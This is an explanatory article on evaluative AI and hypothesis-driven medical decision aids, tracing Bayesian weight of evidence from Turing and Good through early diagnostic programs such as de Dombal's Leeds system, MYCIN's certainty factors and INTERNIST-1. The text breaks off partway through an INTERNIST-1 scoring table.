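# Evaluative AI: decision aids that give evidence for and against each hypothesis

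## Two ways for a decision aid to help

A decision aid is a computer program that helps a person settle a question with several possible answers, such as which disease a patient has or whether a claim in a news story is true. Most aids that researchers have built with machine learning name the answer that the model rates most likely, and many add an explanation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) proposed a different sort of aid, called evaluative AI, which shows people the evidence for and against the answers they are considering and leaves the choice to them. Similar ideas appeared earlier in statistics, in the first programs for medical diagnosis and in the way forensic scientists report to courts.

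### One patient on two screens

A man of 72 with long-standing heart failure comes to an emergency department short of breath. His heart failure may have got worse, or he may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, which is rarer and can kill. He had an operation three weeks ago and his heart is beating fast. Both his legs are swollen, and a blood test shows a high level of BNP, a hormone doctors measure when they suspect worsening heart failure. His weight has not changed since last month, and he has never had a clot or cancer. The patient is invented, but the risk factors for embolism come from *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023), which took them from the records of real patients with the same complaint.

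One program puts a single line at the top of the doctor's screen: worsening heart failure, 78%. Underneath, it lists the findings that contributed to that answer: the history of heart failure, the swollen legs and the high BNP. The doctor can accept or reject the answer.

Another program names several conditions that could explain the breathlessness and ranks none of them. When the doctor picks one, the program lists the findings on either side. After she has picked two, she has this in front of her:

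| Condition she picked | Findings for | Findings against |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Recent operation; fast heart rate | No earlier clot; no cancer; swelling in both legs, where a clot would more often affect one |
| Worsening heart failure | Known heart failure; swollen legs; high BNP | Steady weight |

Each possible answer to a decision problem is a hypothesis, so embolism and worsening heart failure are two hypotheses about this man. Doctors use "differential diagnosis" to mean both the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings and the work of telling those conditions apart. The program that printed "78%" gave what Miller calls recommendation-driven support, in which the aid names the answer it rates highest, with or without an explanation. Hypothesis-driven support shows evidence for and against the hypotheses the user considers and names no best answer. The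 same model could supply both kinds of support. They differ in who decides which hypothesis to examine and in whether the doctor learns which answer the model would have chosen.

Recommendations lead to two typical errors. Over-reliance means following the machine's answer when it is wrong, as the doctor would if the man had a clot and she treated his heart because the machine recommended it. Under-reliance means rejecting the machine's answer when it is right.

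It is hard to reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. Suppose the program is right in 85 cases out of 100 and the doctor, working alone, in 75. If she always follows the program, she is right in 85 cases, and all 15 of her mistakes are over-reliance. She can do better only by overruling it, and only if she corrects more wrong answers than she rejects right ones. An aid that gives no answer strictly removes both errors, because she has no answer to follow or reject. But she can still misread the evidence, the evidence can be faulty, and she can no longer get 85 cases right just by following the program.

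### From findings to explanations

The argument for showing evidence and leaving out the answer rests partly on a view of how people reason when something needs explaining. Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term abductive reasoning for the step that produces a hypothesis. In his scheme, which Igor Douven sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, someone observes a surprising fact, sees that it would be a matter of course if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. For example, a sudden loss of breath is surprising, but a clot in the lungs would make it ordinary, so a doctor has reason to suspect a clot, though no more than that yet. Deduction then works out what else ought to be the case if the hypothesis holds, and induction judges the hypothesis by how many of those consequences turn out to be true. In *Not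 so elementary*, Sooknanan and Seemungal divide medical diagnosis into the same three steps. Abduction supplies the candidates, deduction picks the tests, and induction compares what each candidate predicts with what the doctor finds.

Philosophers today mostly use "abduction" for a later step, the inference that the hypothesis that best explains the evidence is true or probably true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives Bas van Fraassen's well-known objection that the chosen hypothesis is only the best of those someone thought of, and may be "the best of a bad lot". Harry Frankfurt made a related complaint about Peirce's scheme, that the hypothesis already appears among the premises, so anyone using the scheme must have thought of the hypothesis beforehand.

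Both objections affect how aids should be designed. A program that comments only on the diseases a doctor picks cannot help her with one she hasn't thought of, but a program that gives its own answer sometimes will. Miller allows for this by letting the aid suggest a shortlist of likely options, as long as it does not single one out.

Psychologists who studied doctors at work developed an account close to Peirce's. Elstein and Schwarz (2002) reviewed thirty years of this research in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*. In the earliest account, which they call the hypothetico-deductive model, a doctor facing a difficult case forms a few hypotheses early on, works out what further findings each would predict, and looks for those findings. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes the 1970s studies behind this model, in which physicians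 and students thought aloud while examining standardized patients.

The model soon proved to be a poor account of expertise. Medical students tested hypotheses too, but experts had better ones, and a doctor's success on one case did not predict success on the next. Elstein and Schwarz concluded that experienced physicians probably test hypotheses deliberately only when a case is hard, and otherwise recognise a pattern much as people recognise a face. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* similarly describes general practice as mostly intuitive, with some evidence of explicit testing in complex cases.

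If that is right, showing the evidence for each hypothesis should help a specialist with a puzzling patient. On a routine case, it would interrupt someone who already knows the answer. The benefit for a student is harder to predict, because the student would have to pick a disease without suggestions, which novices do badly.

### Fixation on one hypothesis

Rudolph's (2003) doctoral thesis, *Into the big muddy and out again*, studied trainee anaesthetists in simulated emergencies. It defined fixation error as sticking to a single presumed diagnosis despite mounting signs that it is wrong. It also described the opposite failing, "diagnostic vagabonding", in which the clinician jumps from one diagnosis to another without testing or treating any of them thoroughly. According to Miller's reading of the thesis, trainees who fixated did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option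 did not do much better. The best performers jumped to an early conclusion and then searched for evidence against it. This gives some support to a display with an "against" column, and rather less to one that only lays out all the options.

Fixation is common in simulators. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents*, 63% of the subjects made fixation errors or failed to revise a plan when the cues did not fit it. Whether the same thing happens with real patients is harder to establish, because hospital records don't show what a doctor was thinking. Ly and colleagues studied this indirectly, using 108,019 visits to emergency departments of the US Veterans Affairs health system between 2011 and 2018, all by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Before the doctor saw the patient, a nurse typed a short reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure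 in 4.1% of cases.

When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested for pulmonary embolism in 8.8% of visits, compared with 13.4% when it did not, after adjustment for patients' characteristics. When they did test, they did so about 15 minutes later. Emergency doctors also diagnosed fewer embolisms when the note mentioned heart failure, 0.08% compared with 0.23%. But within thirty days, the share of patients diagnosed with an embolism was nearly the same in both groups, 1.2% and 1.1%, which suggests that the clots were already present and that doctors found some of them late.

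The notes were not randomly assigned. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had, on average, a longer history of it and fewer recorded risk factors for clots, and the adjustment can account only for what the records contain. The patients may also have described their own trouble to the doctor as heart failure, in which case their account, rather than the note, influenced the doctor. Ly and colleagues expect that anchoring, their term for leaning too heavily on an early piece of information, explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis. Still, a program that opens with "worsening heart failure, 78%" presents the doctor with a single disease at the start, as the nurse's note did. Ly and colleagues suggest that giving doctors the signs and symptoms instead of a diagnosis might reduce the effect, though they did not test that.

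### What a finding is worth

Elstein and Schwarz list several ways in which doctors misjudge evidence once they have a favourite. They read findings as consistent with a single hypothesis, forget the facts that do not fit, make too much of positive findings and discount negative ones. To call any of these an error one needs a standard for how far a finding ought to move an opinion, and the usual standard is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In that form the rule reads:

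posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the finding, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the stated alternative is true. (Statisticians often take the logarithm of this ratio, which turns the multiplication into addition.)

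Suppose that one in ten patients like the man in the example has an embolism, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that some finding occurs in 80% of patients with an embolism and 20% of those without. Its likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. Counting patients gives the same figure. Of 100 such patients, 10 have an embolism, and 8 of them show the finding. Of the 90 without an embolism, 18 also show it, so 8 of the 26 patients with the finding have an embolism. If the doctor looks for the finding and it is absent, the likelihood ratio is 20 divided by 80, the odds fall to 1 to 36, and the probability drops below 3%.

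So a finding can count strongly in favour of a hypothesis that remains more likely false than true. This is a problem for a display that sorts findings into "for" and "against", because the starting odds appear in neither column. Those odds also vary widely. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian programme that screens infants for cerebral palsy. Nine in ten turn out not to have it, so odds of 1 to 9 are realistic there. In the Veterans Affairs data, about 1.1% of the breathless patients had a diagnosed embolism within a month, which is roughly 1 to 90, and the same finding would raise the probability only to about 4%. The percentage on a recommendation can already include the starting odds, but a doctor with a list of evidence has to supply them herself unless the designer prints them. Elstein and Schwarz thought that probably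 only a minority of clinicians used Bayesian reasoning in daily practice.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the stated alternative. If a fast heart rate occurs in half of patients with an embolism, half of those with worsening heart failure and a tenth of those with neither, it supports embolism over "neither" with a ratio of 5. The ratio against heart failure is 1, so the finding doesn't help the doctor tell those two conditions apart. An entry under "findings for" therefore means little until she knows which alternative the designer used.

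### Judging whether an aid has worked

The simplest way to test a decision aid is to count how often people reach the right answer with it. Many decisions also depend on how sure the person is. A doctor who thinks an embolism is 30% likely will order a scan that she would skip at 1%. The Brier score measures the accuracy of stated probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. For example, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it doesn't.

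The score penalises misplaced confidence, which a count of right answers ignores. If two doctors each name the correct disease in seven cases out of ten, the one who always says "70%" gets 0.21, and the one who always says "95%" gets a worse score of about 0.27. Without changing accuracy, an aid could therefore help by making people less sure of their wrong answers, or do harm by making them surer.

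Hypothesis-driven support also has drawbacks that neither measure captures. The doctor with the table has more to read and work out than the doctor with the single line, and Miller himself expected people to like such aids less. The open questions are whether withholding the recommendation improves decisions, for whom, how much extra time and effort it takes, and how often it leads people to miss correct answers they would otherwise have accepted.

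## How to measure the strength of evidence, 1940–1985

The table for the breathless man gave each finding one entry, as if a recent operation and a fast heart rate were equally strong evidence. To tell which column is stronger overall, a doctor needs a number for each finding and a rule for combining the numbers. The mathematician Alan Turing devised such a system in 1940 or 1941 at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. I. J. Good, his statistical assistant there, spent decades afterwards recommending it to everyone who weighs evidence, including doctors and juries.

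### Scores on Banbury sheets

The German navy enciphered its messages on Enigma machines, and codebreakers had to work out how the machines were set. One of Turing's methods narrowed down the likely settings by collecting many small clues, none of which proved much alone. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalled that the team entered its scores on sheets that printers in the town of Banbury supplied by the tens of thousands. The team therefore named the method Banburismus and the unit of evidence the "ban". A tenth of a ban was a deciban, by analogy with the decibel.

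Turing explained the scoring in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper kept secret for decades. He mentions that Hitler is 52, which dates the passage to 1941 or early 1942. He called the likelihood ratio the "factor", and its logarithm is the weight of evidence. The weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 1 scores 0, a ratio of 10 scores 10 and a ratio of 100 scores 20. A ratio of 4 scores +6.0 and a ratio of 1/4 scores −6.0, so equally strong findings for and against a hypothesis get the same number with opposite signs.

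His first example is medical. One man in five dies of heart failure, and the problem is to find the probability that a particular man died of it, given three facts about him.

| Fact | Share of heart-failure deaths | Share of other deaths | Ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in his bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10.0 |

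The weights add up to 18.1 decibans. Adding the prior odds of 1 to 4, or −6.0 decibans, gives 12.1 decibans. That corresponds to odds of 16 to 1 in favor of heart failure, a probability of about 94%. Turing described his facts as "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".

He then used the same scoring on a Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword. To test a guess at the keyword's first letter, he undid the shift on every letter which that part of the keyword had enciphered, and scored the resulting letters by how common they are in English. One guess produced three S's, which together scored 17, an O at 5 and an A at 7. It also produced a C and a W at −5 each, a V at −10 and a Q at −26, for a total of −17. Turing was working in half-decibans, so this evidence divided the odds on that guess by about seven. The method adds numbers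 to the doctor's table, and they matter because one rare letter, the Q, outweighed the three S's.

In his 1985 survey *Weight of Evidence*, Good recalled that half-decibans were his idea. When he arrived at Bletchley, the entries on the sheets had decimal points, as in "3.6". He proposed rounding to the nearest half-deciban so that nobody had to write the decimal point, which reduced eyestrain and probably prevented some arithmetical errors. He also told Turing that the factor was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, and Turing replied, "I suppose so".

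### Why the weights add

The same addition works for the breathless patient. Prior odds of 1 to 9 on an embolism are −9.5 decibans. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 adds 6.0. Another finding is one-third as probable with an embolism as without one, so its likelihood ratio is 1/3 and it subtracts 4.8. The total of −8.3 decibans converts to odds of 4 to 27, or a probability of about 13%.

*A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010) goes through the reasoning one finding at a time. The doctor's odds after the first finding become the prior odds for the second. Strictly, the second likelihood ratio should then compare how often the second finding occurs with and without an embolism among patients who already show the first. If the two findings are conditionally independent, both among patients with an embolism and among patients without one, this ratio is the same as for patients in general,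 and the doctor can look up each ratio separately. The ratios then multiply, so their logarithms add.

Pieces of evidence in codebreaking and medicine are rarely exactly independent. Turing treated the letters of his cipher as independent, noting that this was not quite correct but was a useful approximation. The approximation fails badly when two findings record the same fact. Suppose the nurse and the doctor each record the same fast pulse, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. A program that starts at −9.5 decibans and counts both entries gets −9.5 + 6.0 + 6.0 = 2.5 decibans, a probability of 64%. The correct total is −3.5 decibans, or 31%. Once the first entry is known, the second is certain to match it whether or not the man has a clot, so the second entry has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a weight of zero.

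Most overlaps are partial. Suppose two findings each occur in 80% of patients with an embolism and 20% of those without, but tend to occur together. Among patients with the first finding, 90% of those with an embolism and 60% of those without one also have the second. The second finding's likelihood ratio is then 90/60, or 1.5, so it should add 1.8 decibans instead of the 6.0 it would add on its own. A list that gives each finding its own line doesn't show the overlap, and a doctor who adds up the lines will usually end up too confident.

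### More than two hypotheses

Turing's factor compares a hypothesis with its negation. When there are two hypotheses, the negation of one is the other. When there are three, the negation is a mixture of the other two, and the factor depends on their proportions in the mixture.

Suppose a finding has a probability of 0.6 under hypothesis A, 0.9 under B and 0.1 under C. If B and C are equally likely, the probability of the finding when A is false is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the finding supports A by 0.8 decibans. If B is three times as likely as C, the probability when A is false is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The ratio drops to 0.6/0.7, about 0.86, and the finding counts against A by 0.7 decibans. Changing the prior odds between B and C has moved the finding from the "for" column to the "against" column, even though its probability under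 each hypothesis is the same.

Adding weights can also give the wrong answer when a hypothesis is a mixture. Suppose B and C again start out equally likely, and a second finding has the same probabilities as the first and is independent of it under each of the three hypotheses. The first finding supports A, but it also makes B nine times as likely as C. If A is false, the second finding now has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Its ratio for A is 0.6/0.82, so it counts against A by 1.4 decibans, and the two findings together count slightly against A. A program that scored each finding separately and added the scores would report 1.6 decibans in favour. Good noted that simply adding weights usually requires both the hypothesis and its negation to be "simple", meaning that neither is a mixture of this kind.

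Comparing hypotheses in pairs avoids the difficulty. In the example, whatever the priors, the finding counts against A by 1.8 decibans when the alternative is B and in favour of A by 7.8 when the alternative is C. D'Agostini notes that adding another hypothesis changes all the absolute probabilities but not the odds between any existing pair. So an aid that compares embolism with heart failure needs only the figures for those two conditions, whereas one that lists findings for and against embolism alone needs an assumption about how common every other cause of breathlessness is.

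The calculation must also assume that the list of causes is complete. Turing imagined three intercepted messages that all had V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th. He guessed that the prior probability of a fixed rule putting those letters there was one in five million. The chance of random letters producing all three matches was one in 676 cubed, or about one in 309 million, so the odds were roughly 60 to 1 in favour of a rule. He then called the argument partly fallacious because it allowed only for that rule or for random letters. He wrote that the possibilities were endless. The pair might change from day to day, for instance, or VG might stand for a common pair of letters such as TH.

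### What Good claimed for weight of evidence

After the war Turing turned to computers. *The legacy of Bletchley Park on UK mathematics* (2024) describes how Good became a prominent advocate of Bayesian statistics, starting with his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had already published the formula for updating odds in 1921. Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher who named abduction, had used the logarithm in an 1878 paper and called it weight of evidence. Good later described Peirce's version as a special case that Peirce had not put in Bayesian terms. According to Good, the philosopher Isaac Levi read Peirce as an opponent of Bayesian reasoning.

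In the 1985 survey, Good argued that the definition follows from what people already mean by "weight of evidence." The weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The final probability should depend only on the weight and the initial probability. These two conditions make the weight an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. If the weights of successive pieces of evidence must also add when the evidence is combined, the function must be the logarithm, and only the unit can be chosen freely.

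Good argued against a more obvious measure of evidence, the rise in probability. A finding that takes a hypothesis from 50% to 75% and one that takes it from 75% to 100% both add 25 percentage points, but only the second proves the hypothesis. The first is worth 4.8 decibans, and the second is worth infinitely many.

In the published discussion of the survey, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that the measure could give contradictory advice. If two trials each come out 0 or 1 with equal probability but rarely agree, both might come out 1 only 5% of the time. Learning that the first came out 1 then raises the probability that both did from 5% to 10%, so the evidence supports that claim. It also lowers the probability that the second came out 1 from 50% to 10%, so it counts against that claim. But once the first result is known, the two claims are equivalent, and Seidenfeld asked how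 one fact could be a reason both for and against a single belief. Good replied that the claims had started at different odds, 1 to 19 and evens, and that both were now correctly at 1 to 9. The result had already been taken into account, he said, and counting it again would be like trying to double its true weight. Good's answer is correct, but it means accepting that a weight measures how much a finding has changed the odds of a claim, not what those odds now are.

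In 1979 Good wrote that a deciban or half-deciban is about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive, and that the unit would eventually improve the judgement of doctors and lawyers. One deciban raises a probability of 50% to about 56%. He offered the threshold by analogy with the decibel and reported no experiment to support it. In 1985 he conjectured that juries, detectives and doctors would come to express their judgements in these terms, partly because one ratio is easier to judge than two tiny probabilities. Most doctors were not doing so by 2002, if Elstein and Schwarz were right that only a minority reasoned with Bayes' rule at all. Good recognised that jurors would have trouble choosing a prior probability of guilt, which is far smaller for a random person in the world than for someone from the village where the crime took place. He advised judging the final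 odds directly as well as by calculation, and checking that the two agree.

Even a correctly calculated weight can mislead. Turing calculated how much the total would vary between investigations, assuming it follows a normal distribution. If an investigation yields 16 decibans in favour of the truth on average (a factor of 40), then about one investigation in six yields less than 4 decibans (a factor of 2.5), and about one in 740 yields more than 20 decibans in favour of the wrong answer. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) finds a spread of similar size in a numerical example and, without claiming a general proof, recommends checking the variance before acting on a likelihood ratio.

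### Putting the numbers into words

Since few people think in decibans, statisticians have described ranges of the ratio in words. Jeffreys produced the best-known scale, and Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery published a widely cited revision in 1995.

| Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | 0 to 5 | Barely worth mentioning | Not worth more than a bare mention |
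| 3.2 to 10 | 5 to 10 | Substantial | Substantial |
| 10 to 32 | 10 to 15 | Strong | Strong |
| 32 to 100 | 15 to 20 | Very strong | Strong |
| Over 100 | Over 20 | Decisive | Decisive |

Jeffreys's boundaries fall at every half-ban because those are round numbers on a logarithmic scale, and evidence doesn't change in kind there. A ratio of 9.9 is "substantial" and a ratio of 10.1 is "strong", though no one could tell the difference between them. Jeffreys called a ratio of 50 "very strong", but Kass and Raftery called it only "strong". Forensic scientists later wrote their own scales for court reports, with different words and boundaries.

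Verbal labels are also less useful than weights because they cannot be added. Three independent findings of 4 decibans each fall in Jeffreys's lowest class, "barely worth mentioning", so a reader could fairly skip all three. Together they come to 12 decibans, which he would call strong.

The older label "significant" has a different fault, because it can be applied without considering any alternative hypothesis. Good imagined a casino urn with 100 balls, some black and some white, from which a gambler draws one ball at a time and puts it back. After 90,000 draws, black has come up 45,300 times. If the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, a result at least that lopsided has a probability of 4.55%, so the usual 5% rule rejects an even split. But 50.3% of the draws were black, and the nearest other possibility is an urn with 51 black balls. The draws are more than 400 times as probable with an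 even split as with that urn.

Jeffreys's labels do not account for the prior odds. He nearly always assumed that a hypothesis started at even odds, so the likelihood ratio equaled the final odds and "decisive" was a fair word for 100 to 1. For the veterans, whose prior odds of an embolism were roughly 1 to 90, a "decisive" ratio of 100 would raise the probability to only about 53%.

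## The first diagnostic programs, 1959–1984

Few doctors scored evidence as Good had hoped, but a computer could do the arithmetic for them. In 1959 Robert Ledley, who had trained as a dentist and a physicist, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist, published an account of diagnosis that a programmer could follow. They used logic to rule out impossible diagnoses, probability to weigh the rest, and a calculation of expected benefit to choose the treatment.

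The logical step works by listing the possible combinations of diseases and symptoms. With two diseases, A and B, and two symptoms, 1 and 2, there are 16 combinations, because each disease and symptom can be present or absent. Medical knowledge rules some of them out. Suppose everyone with B has symptom 1, everyone with A alone has symptom 2, nobody with B alone has symptom 2, and nobody has a symptom without having at least one of the diseases. Six combinations remain. A patient with symptom 2 but not symptom 1 must have A alone. A patient with symptom 1 but not symptom 2 may have B alone or both diseases, and these rules cannot determine which.

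Bayes' rule can compare the hypothesis that a patient has disease B alone with the hypothesis that the patient has both B and a second disease. If 3% of a doctor's patients have B alone, all of them with a given pattern of symptoms, and 1% have both diseases, half of them with that pattern, the odds for a patient with the pattern are 3 to 0.5, or 6 to 1, in favour of B alone.

Few clinicians in 1959 knew any symbolic logic or probability theory, and the method needed figures that hospitals did not keep. The number of possible disease combinations was also an obstacle, because it doubles with each disease added and exceeds a million for 20 diseases. Most of the programs that followed simplified the problem by covering a single complaint or by replacing measured frequencies with experts' judgements.

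### Abdominal pain in Leeds

The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at the General Infirmary in Leeds limited their program to acute abdominal pain. Seven categories covered more than 95% of the patients admitted with it, among them appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors found no apparent cause. The computer calculated the probability of each category using Bayes' rule. Programs of this kind usually treat the findings as conditionally independent, which is why the method was nicknamed "Idiot Bayes".

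Between January and December 1971 the group studied 304 patients. They entered into the computer the findings that the registrar, a surgeon in mid-training, had recorded on first seeing each patient. They hid the computer's answer from the surgical team so that it could not affect treatment. The final diagnosis usually came from an operation. The computer's top-ranked category was right in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, registrars in 77.0% and the most junior doctors, the house surgeons, in 72.2%.

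The computer's errors were counted strictly. The 25 included eight patients with conditions outside its list and two whose findings the doctors could not agree on. The senior doctors had often seen the patients hours later, when the signs were clearer. The most important decision was whether to operate for appendicitis. The computer classified six patients with non-specific pain as having appendicitis, while the senior doctors classified 27 that way. Surgeons performed more than twenty operations that found nothing to treat, and they kept six patients with appendicitis under observation for over eight hours.

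This trial compared a computer alone with doctors alone, so it could not show whether doctors would decide better with the computer's help. When the series reached 552 patients, the computer's accuracy was 91.5% and the doctors' was 81.2%, about the same gap as before, but the doctors had improved markedly during the trial. The proportion of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed in August 1972, the figures drifted back towards their old levels. The doctors may have benefited from the computer's answers, from regular feedback on their own, or from having to record the same findings for every patient. Since the improvement faded, they had probably not learned a lasting skill.

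*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) was a much larger study, which compared periods before and after the system was introduced in eight centres, with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Diagnosis improved while the computer was in use, and the two periods had a similar mix of cases. But like the earlier study, it could not separate the effect of the computer's advice from the effects of everything else introduced with it.

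The Leeds group also compared two sources for the program's probabilities. In *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) ran the program on 472 patients, once with frequencies counted in 600 earlier patients and once with probabilities estimated by six clinicians. The program did better with the counted frequencies. This made it harder to extend the method to the rest of medicine, where no one had collected such counts.

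De Dombal's colleagues compared their computer to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor is free to disregard. The computer did leave the decision to the doctor, but it produced a ranking of diseases, whereas a stethoscope transmits sound. The ranking makes the computer a form of recommendation-driven support.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN, built by a group at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan gave it a method for handling uncertainty that later became standard in rule-based programs, according to Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* (2016). MYCIN's rules had the form "if this evidence, then this hypothesis". An example might be "if an organism takes up a certain violet stain and grows in clumps, then it is *Staphylococcus*". Each rule had a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1.

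The designers first modelled these numbers on Bayes' rule but later rejected a purely probabilistic reading of them, as *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts. A probability of 70% for a hypothesis leaves 30% for its negation, but a doctor who thinks a finding moderately supports *Staphylococcus* does not think it also slightly supports the absence of *Staphylococcus*. Notes from the University of Texas at Austin add Shortliffe's argument that a scale from 0 to 1 does not suit the way doctors "rule out" a disease. He and Buchanan therefore kept separate measures of belief and disbelief, and took the figures from experts, who rated their rules from 1 to 10, according to *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999).

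The measure of belief is the share of the remaining doubt that a finding removes:

measure of belief = (new probability − old probability) ÷ (1 − old probability)

The measure of disbelief is the share of the existing probability that a finding destroys:

measure of disbelief = (old probability − new probability) ÷ old probability

The certainty factor is the measure of belief minus the measure of disbelief. For a single finding, one of the two measures is always zero, because the finding either raises the probability of the hypothesis or lowers it.

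MYCIN combined findings on the same side by reducing the remaining doubt in proportion to each finding's factor. Two findings supporting a hypothesis with factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.8. If another finding counts against the hypothesis with a measure of disbelief of 0.4, MYCIN subtracts that from 0.8, leaving a factor of 0.4.

Plain subtraction goes wrong when one side has many findings. Nine findings of 0.5 each bring the measure of belief to 0.998, but a single contrary finding of 0.8 then cuts the certainty factor to about 0.2, cancelling most of their effect. The designers later divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two measures, which gives 0.99 for the same evidence.

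Rules could also form chains, with the conclusion of one serving as evidence for the next. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, gave the example of a person who likes both parties and backpacking alone. Liking parties supports "extrovert" at 0.8, and liking backpacking alone counts against it at −0.5. The revised formula gives (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If being an extrovert supports "does social work" at 0.4, the program multiplies 0.6 by 0.4 and reports 0.24.

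### What certainty factors assume

The two measures use different scales. In the earlier embolism example, findings with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 had equal and opposite weights. Under the formal definition, however, the supporting finding gets a certainty factor of only +0.23, and the contrary finding gets −0.73.

Heckerman showed that the mismatch makes the result depend on the order of the evidence. For example, a hypothesis might start at 40%, with one finding that has a factor of +0.7 and another that has a factor of −0.5. If the favourable finding comes first, the probability rises to 82% and then falls to 41%. If the unfavourable one comes first, the probability falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. Shortliffe and Buchanan had required that order should not matter, so their probabilistic definition contradicted their own conditions.

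Heckerman kept the conditions and replaced the definition. Any probabilistic measure that meets them, he found, must be a rescaled likelihood ratio. The simplest version is:

certainty factor = (likelihood ratio − 1) ÷ (likelihood ratio + 1)

A ratio of 4 becomes +0.6 and a ratio of 1/4 becomes −0.6. Two independent findings with ratios of 4 have a combined ratio of 16, which this formula converts to 0.88, while MYCIN's own rule for combining 0.6 with 0.6 gives 0.84. So MYCIN was doing something close to adding Turing's weights of evidence, even though its designers had turned away from probability. Weights of evidence also answer the designers' objection about the 30%. A finding with a ratio of 4 for a hypothesis has a ratio of 1/4 for its negation, so it counts against the negation, as the doctors felt it should.

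The rescaling also exposed the method's assumptions. MYCIN gave a rule the same factor regardless of the patient's other findings, which is correct only if the findings are conditionally independent. The network of rules must also form a tree, because the program counts a finding twice if it reaches a conclusion by two routes. Heckerman thought that practical applications rarely met these conditions.

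The output could also mislead readers because a certainty factor measures a change in belief, regardless of where the belief started. If the evidence raises the probability of one organism from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%, their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75. A program that ranks by certainty factor therefore puts the less probable organism first. Adams had already found faults in the definition of certainty factors in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976).

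Shortliffe and Buchanan defended the certainty factor model by pointing out that MYCIN performed as well as human experts. That is evidence that the program worked on infections, where experts had written the rules to work together. It gives less reason to trust a single certainty factor on its own, which is how a doctor would read it in a list of evidence.

### How INTERNIST-1 scored a disease

INTERNIST-1 covered most of internal medicine. The computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers created it at the University of Pittsburgh, and Pople studied Myers's reasoning by having him think aloud over difficult cases. An early version reasoned from the causes of disease, but it became too slow as findings accumulated, and the team dropped it after a year for a simpler approach.

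Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, described a knowledge base of over 500 diseases that had taken 15 person-years to compile. (This is Randolph Miller, a physician, not the Miller who proposed evaluative AI.) Each disease had a list of findings, each with two ratings. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and the frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. A third rating, the import, applied to the finding regardless of disease and measured how important it was to explain that finding in any patient. Massive enlargement of the spleen had an import of 5 and loss of appetite an import of 1, according to *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*.

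The program turned the ratings into points and added them up. Here is the score for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, in an invented patient who has been drinking, has no fever and has a massively enlarged spleen:

| Finding | Status | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent drinking | Explained by the disease | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Tender upper right abdomen | Explained | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
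| Jaundice | Explained | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Loss of appetite | Explained | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Fever | Expected but absent | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Massively enlarged spleen | Present but unexplained | Import 5 | −40 |
| **Total** | | | **−30** |

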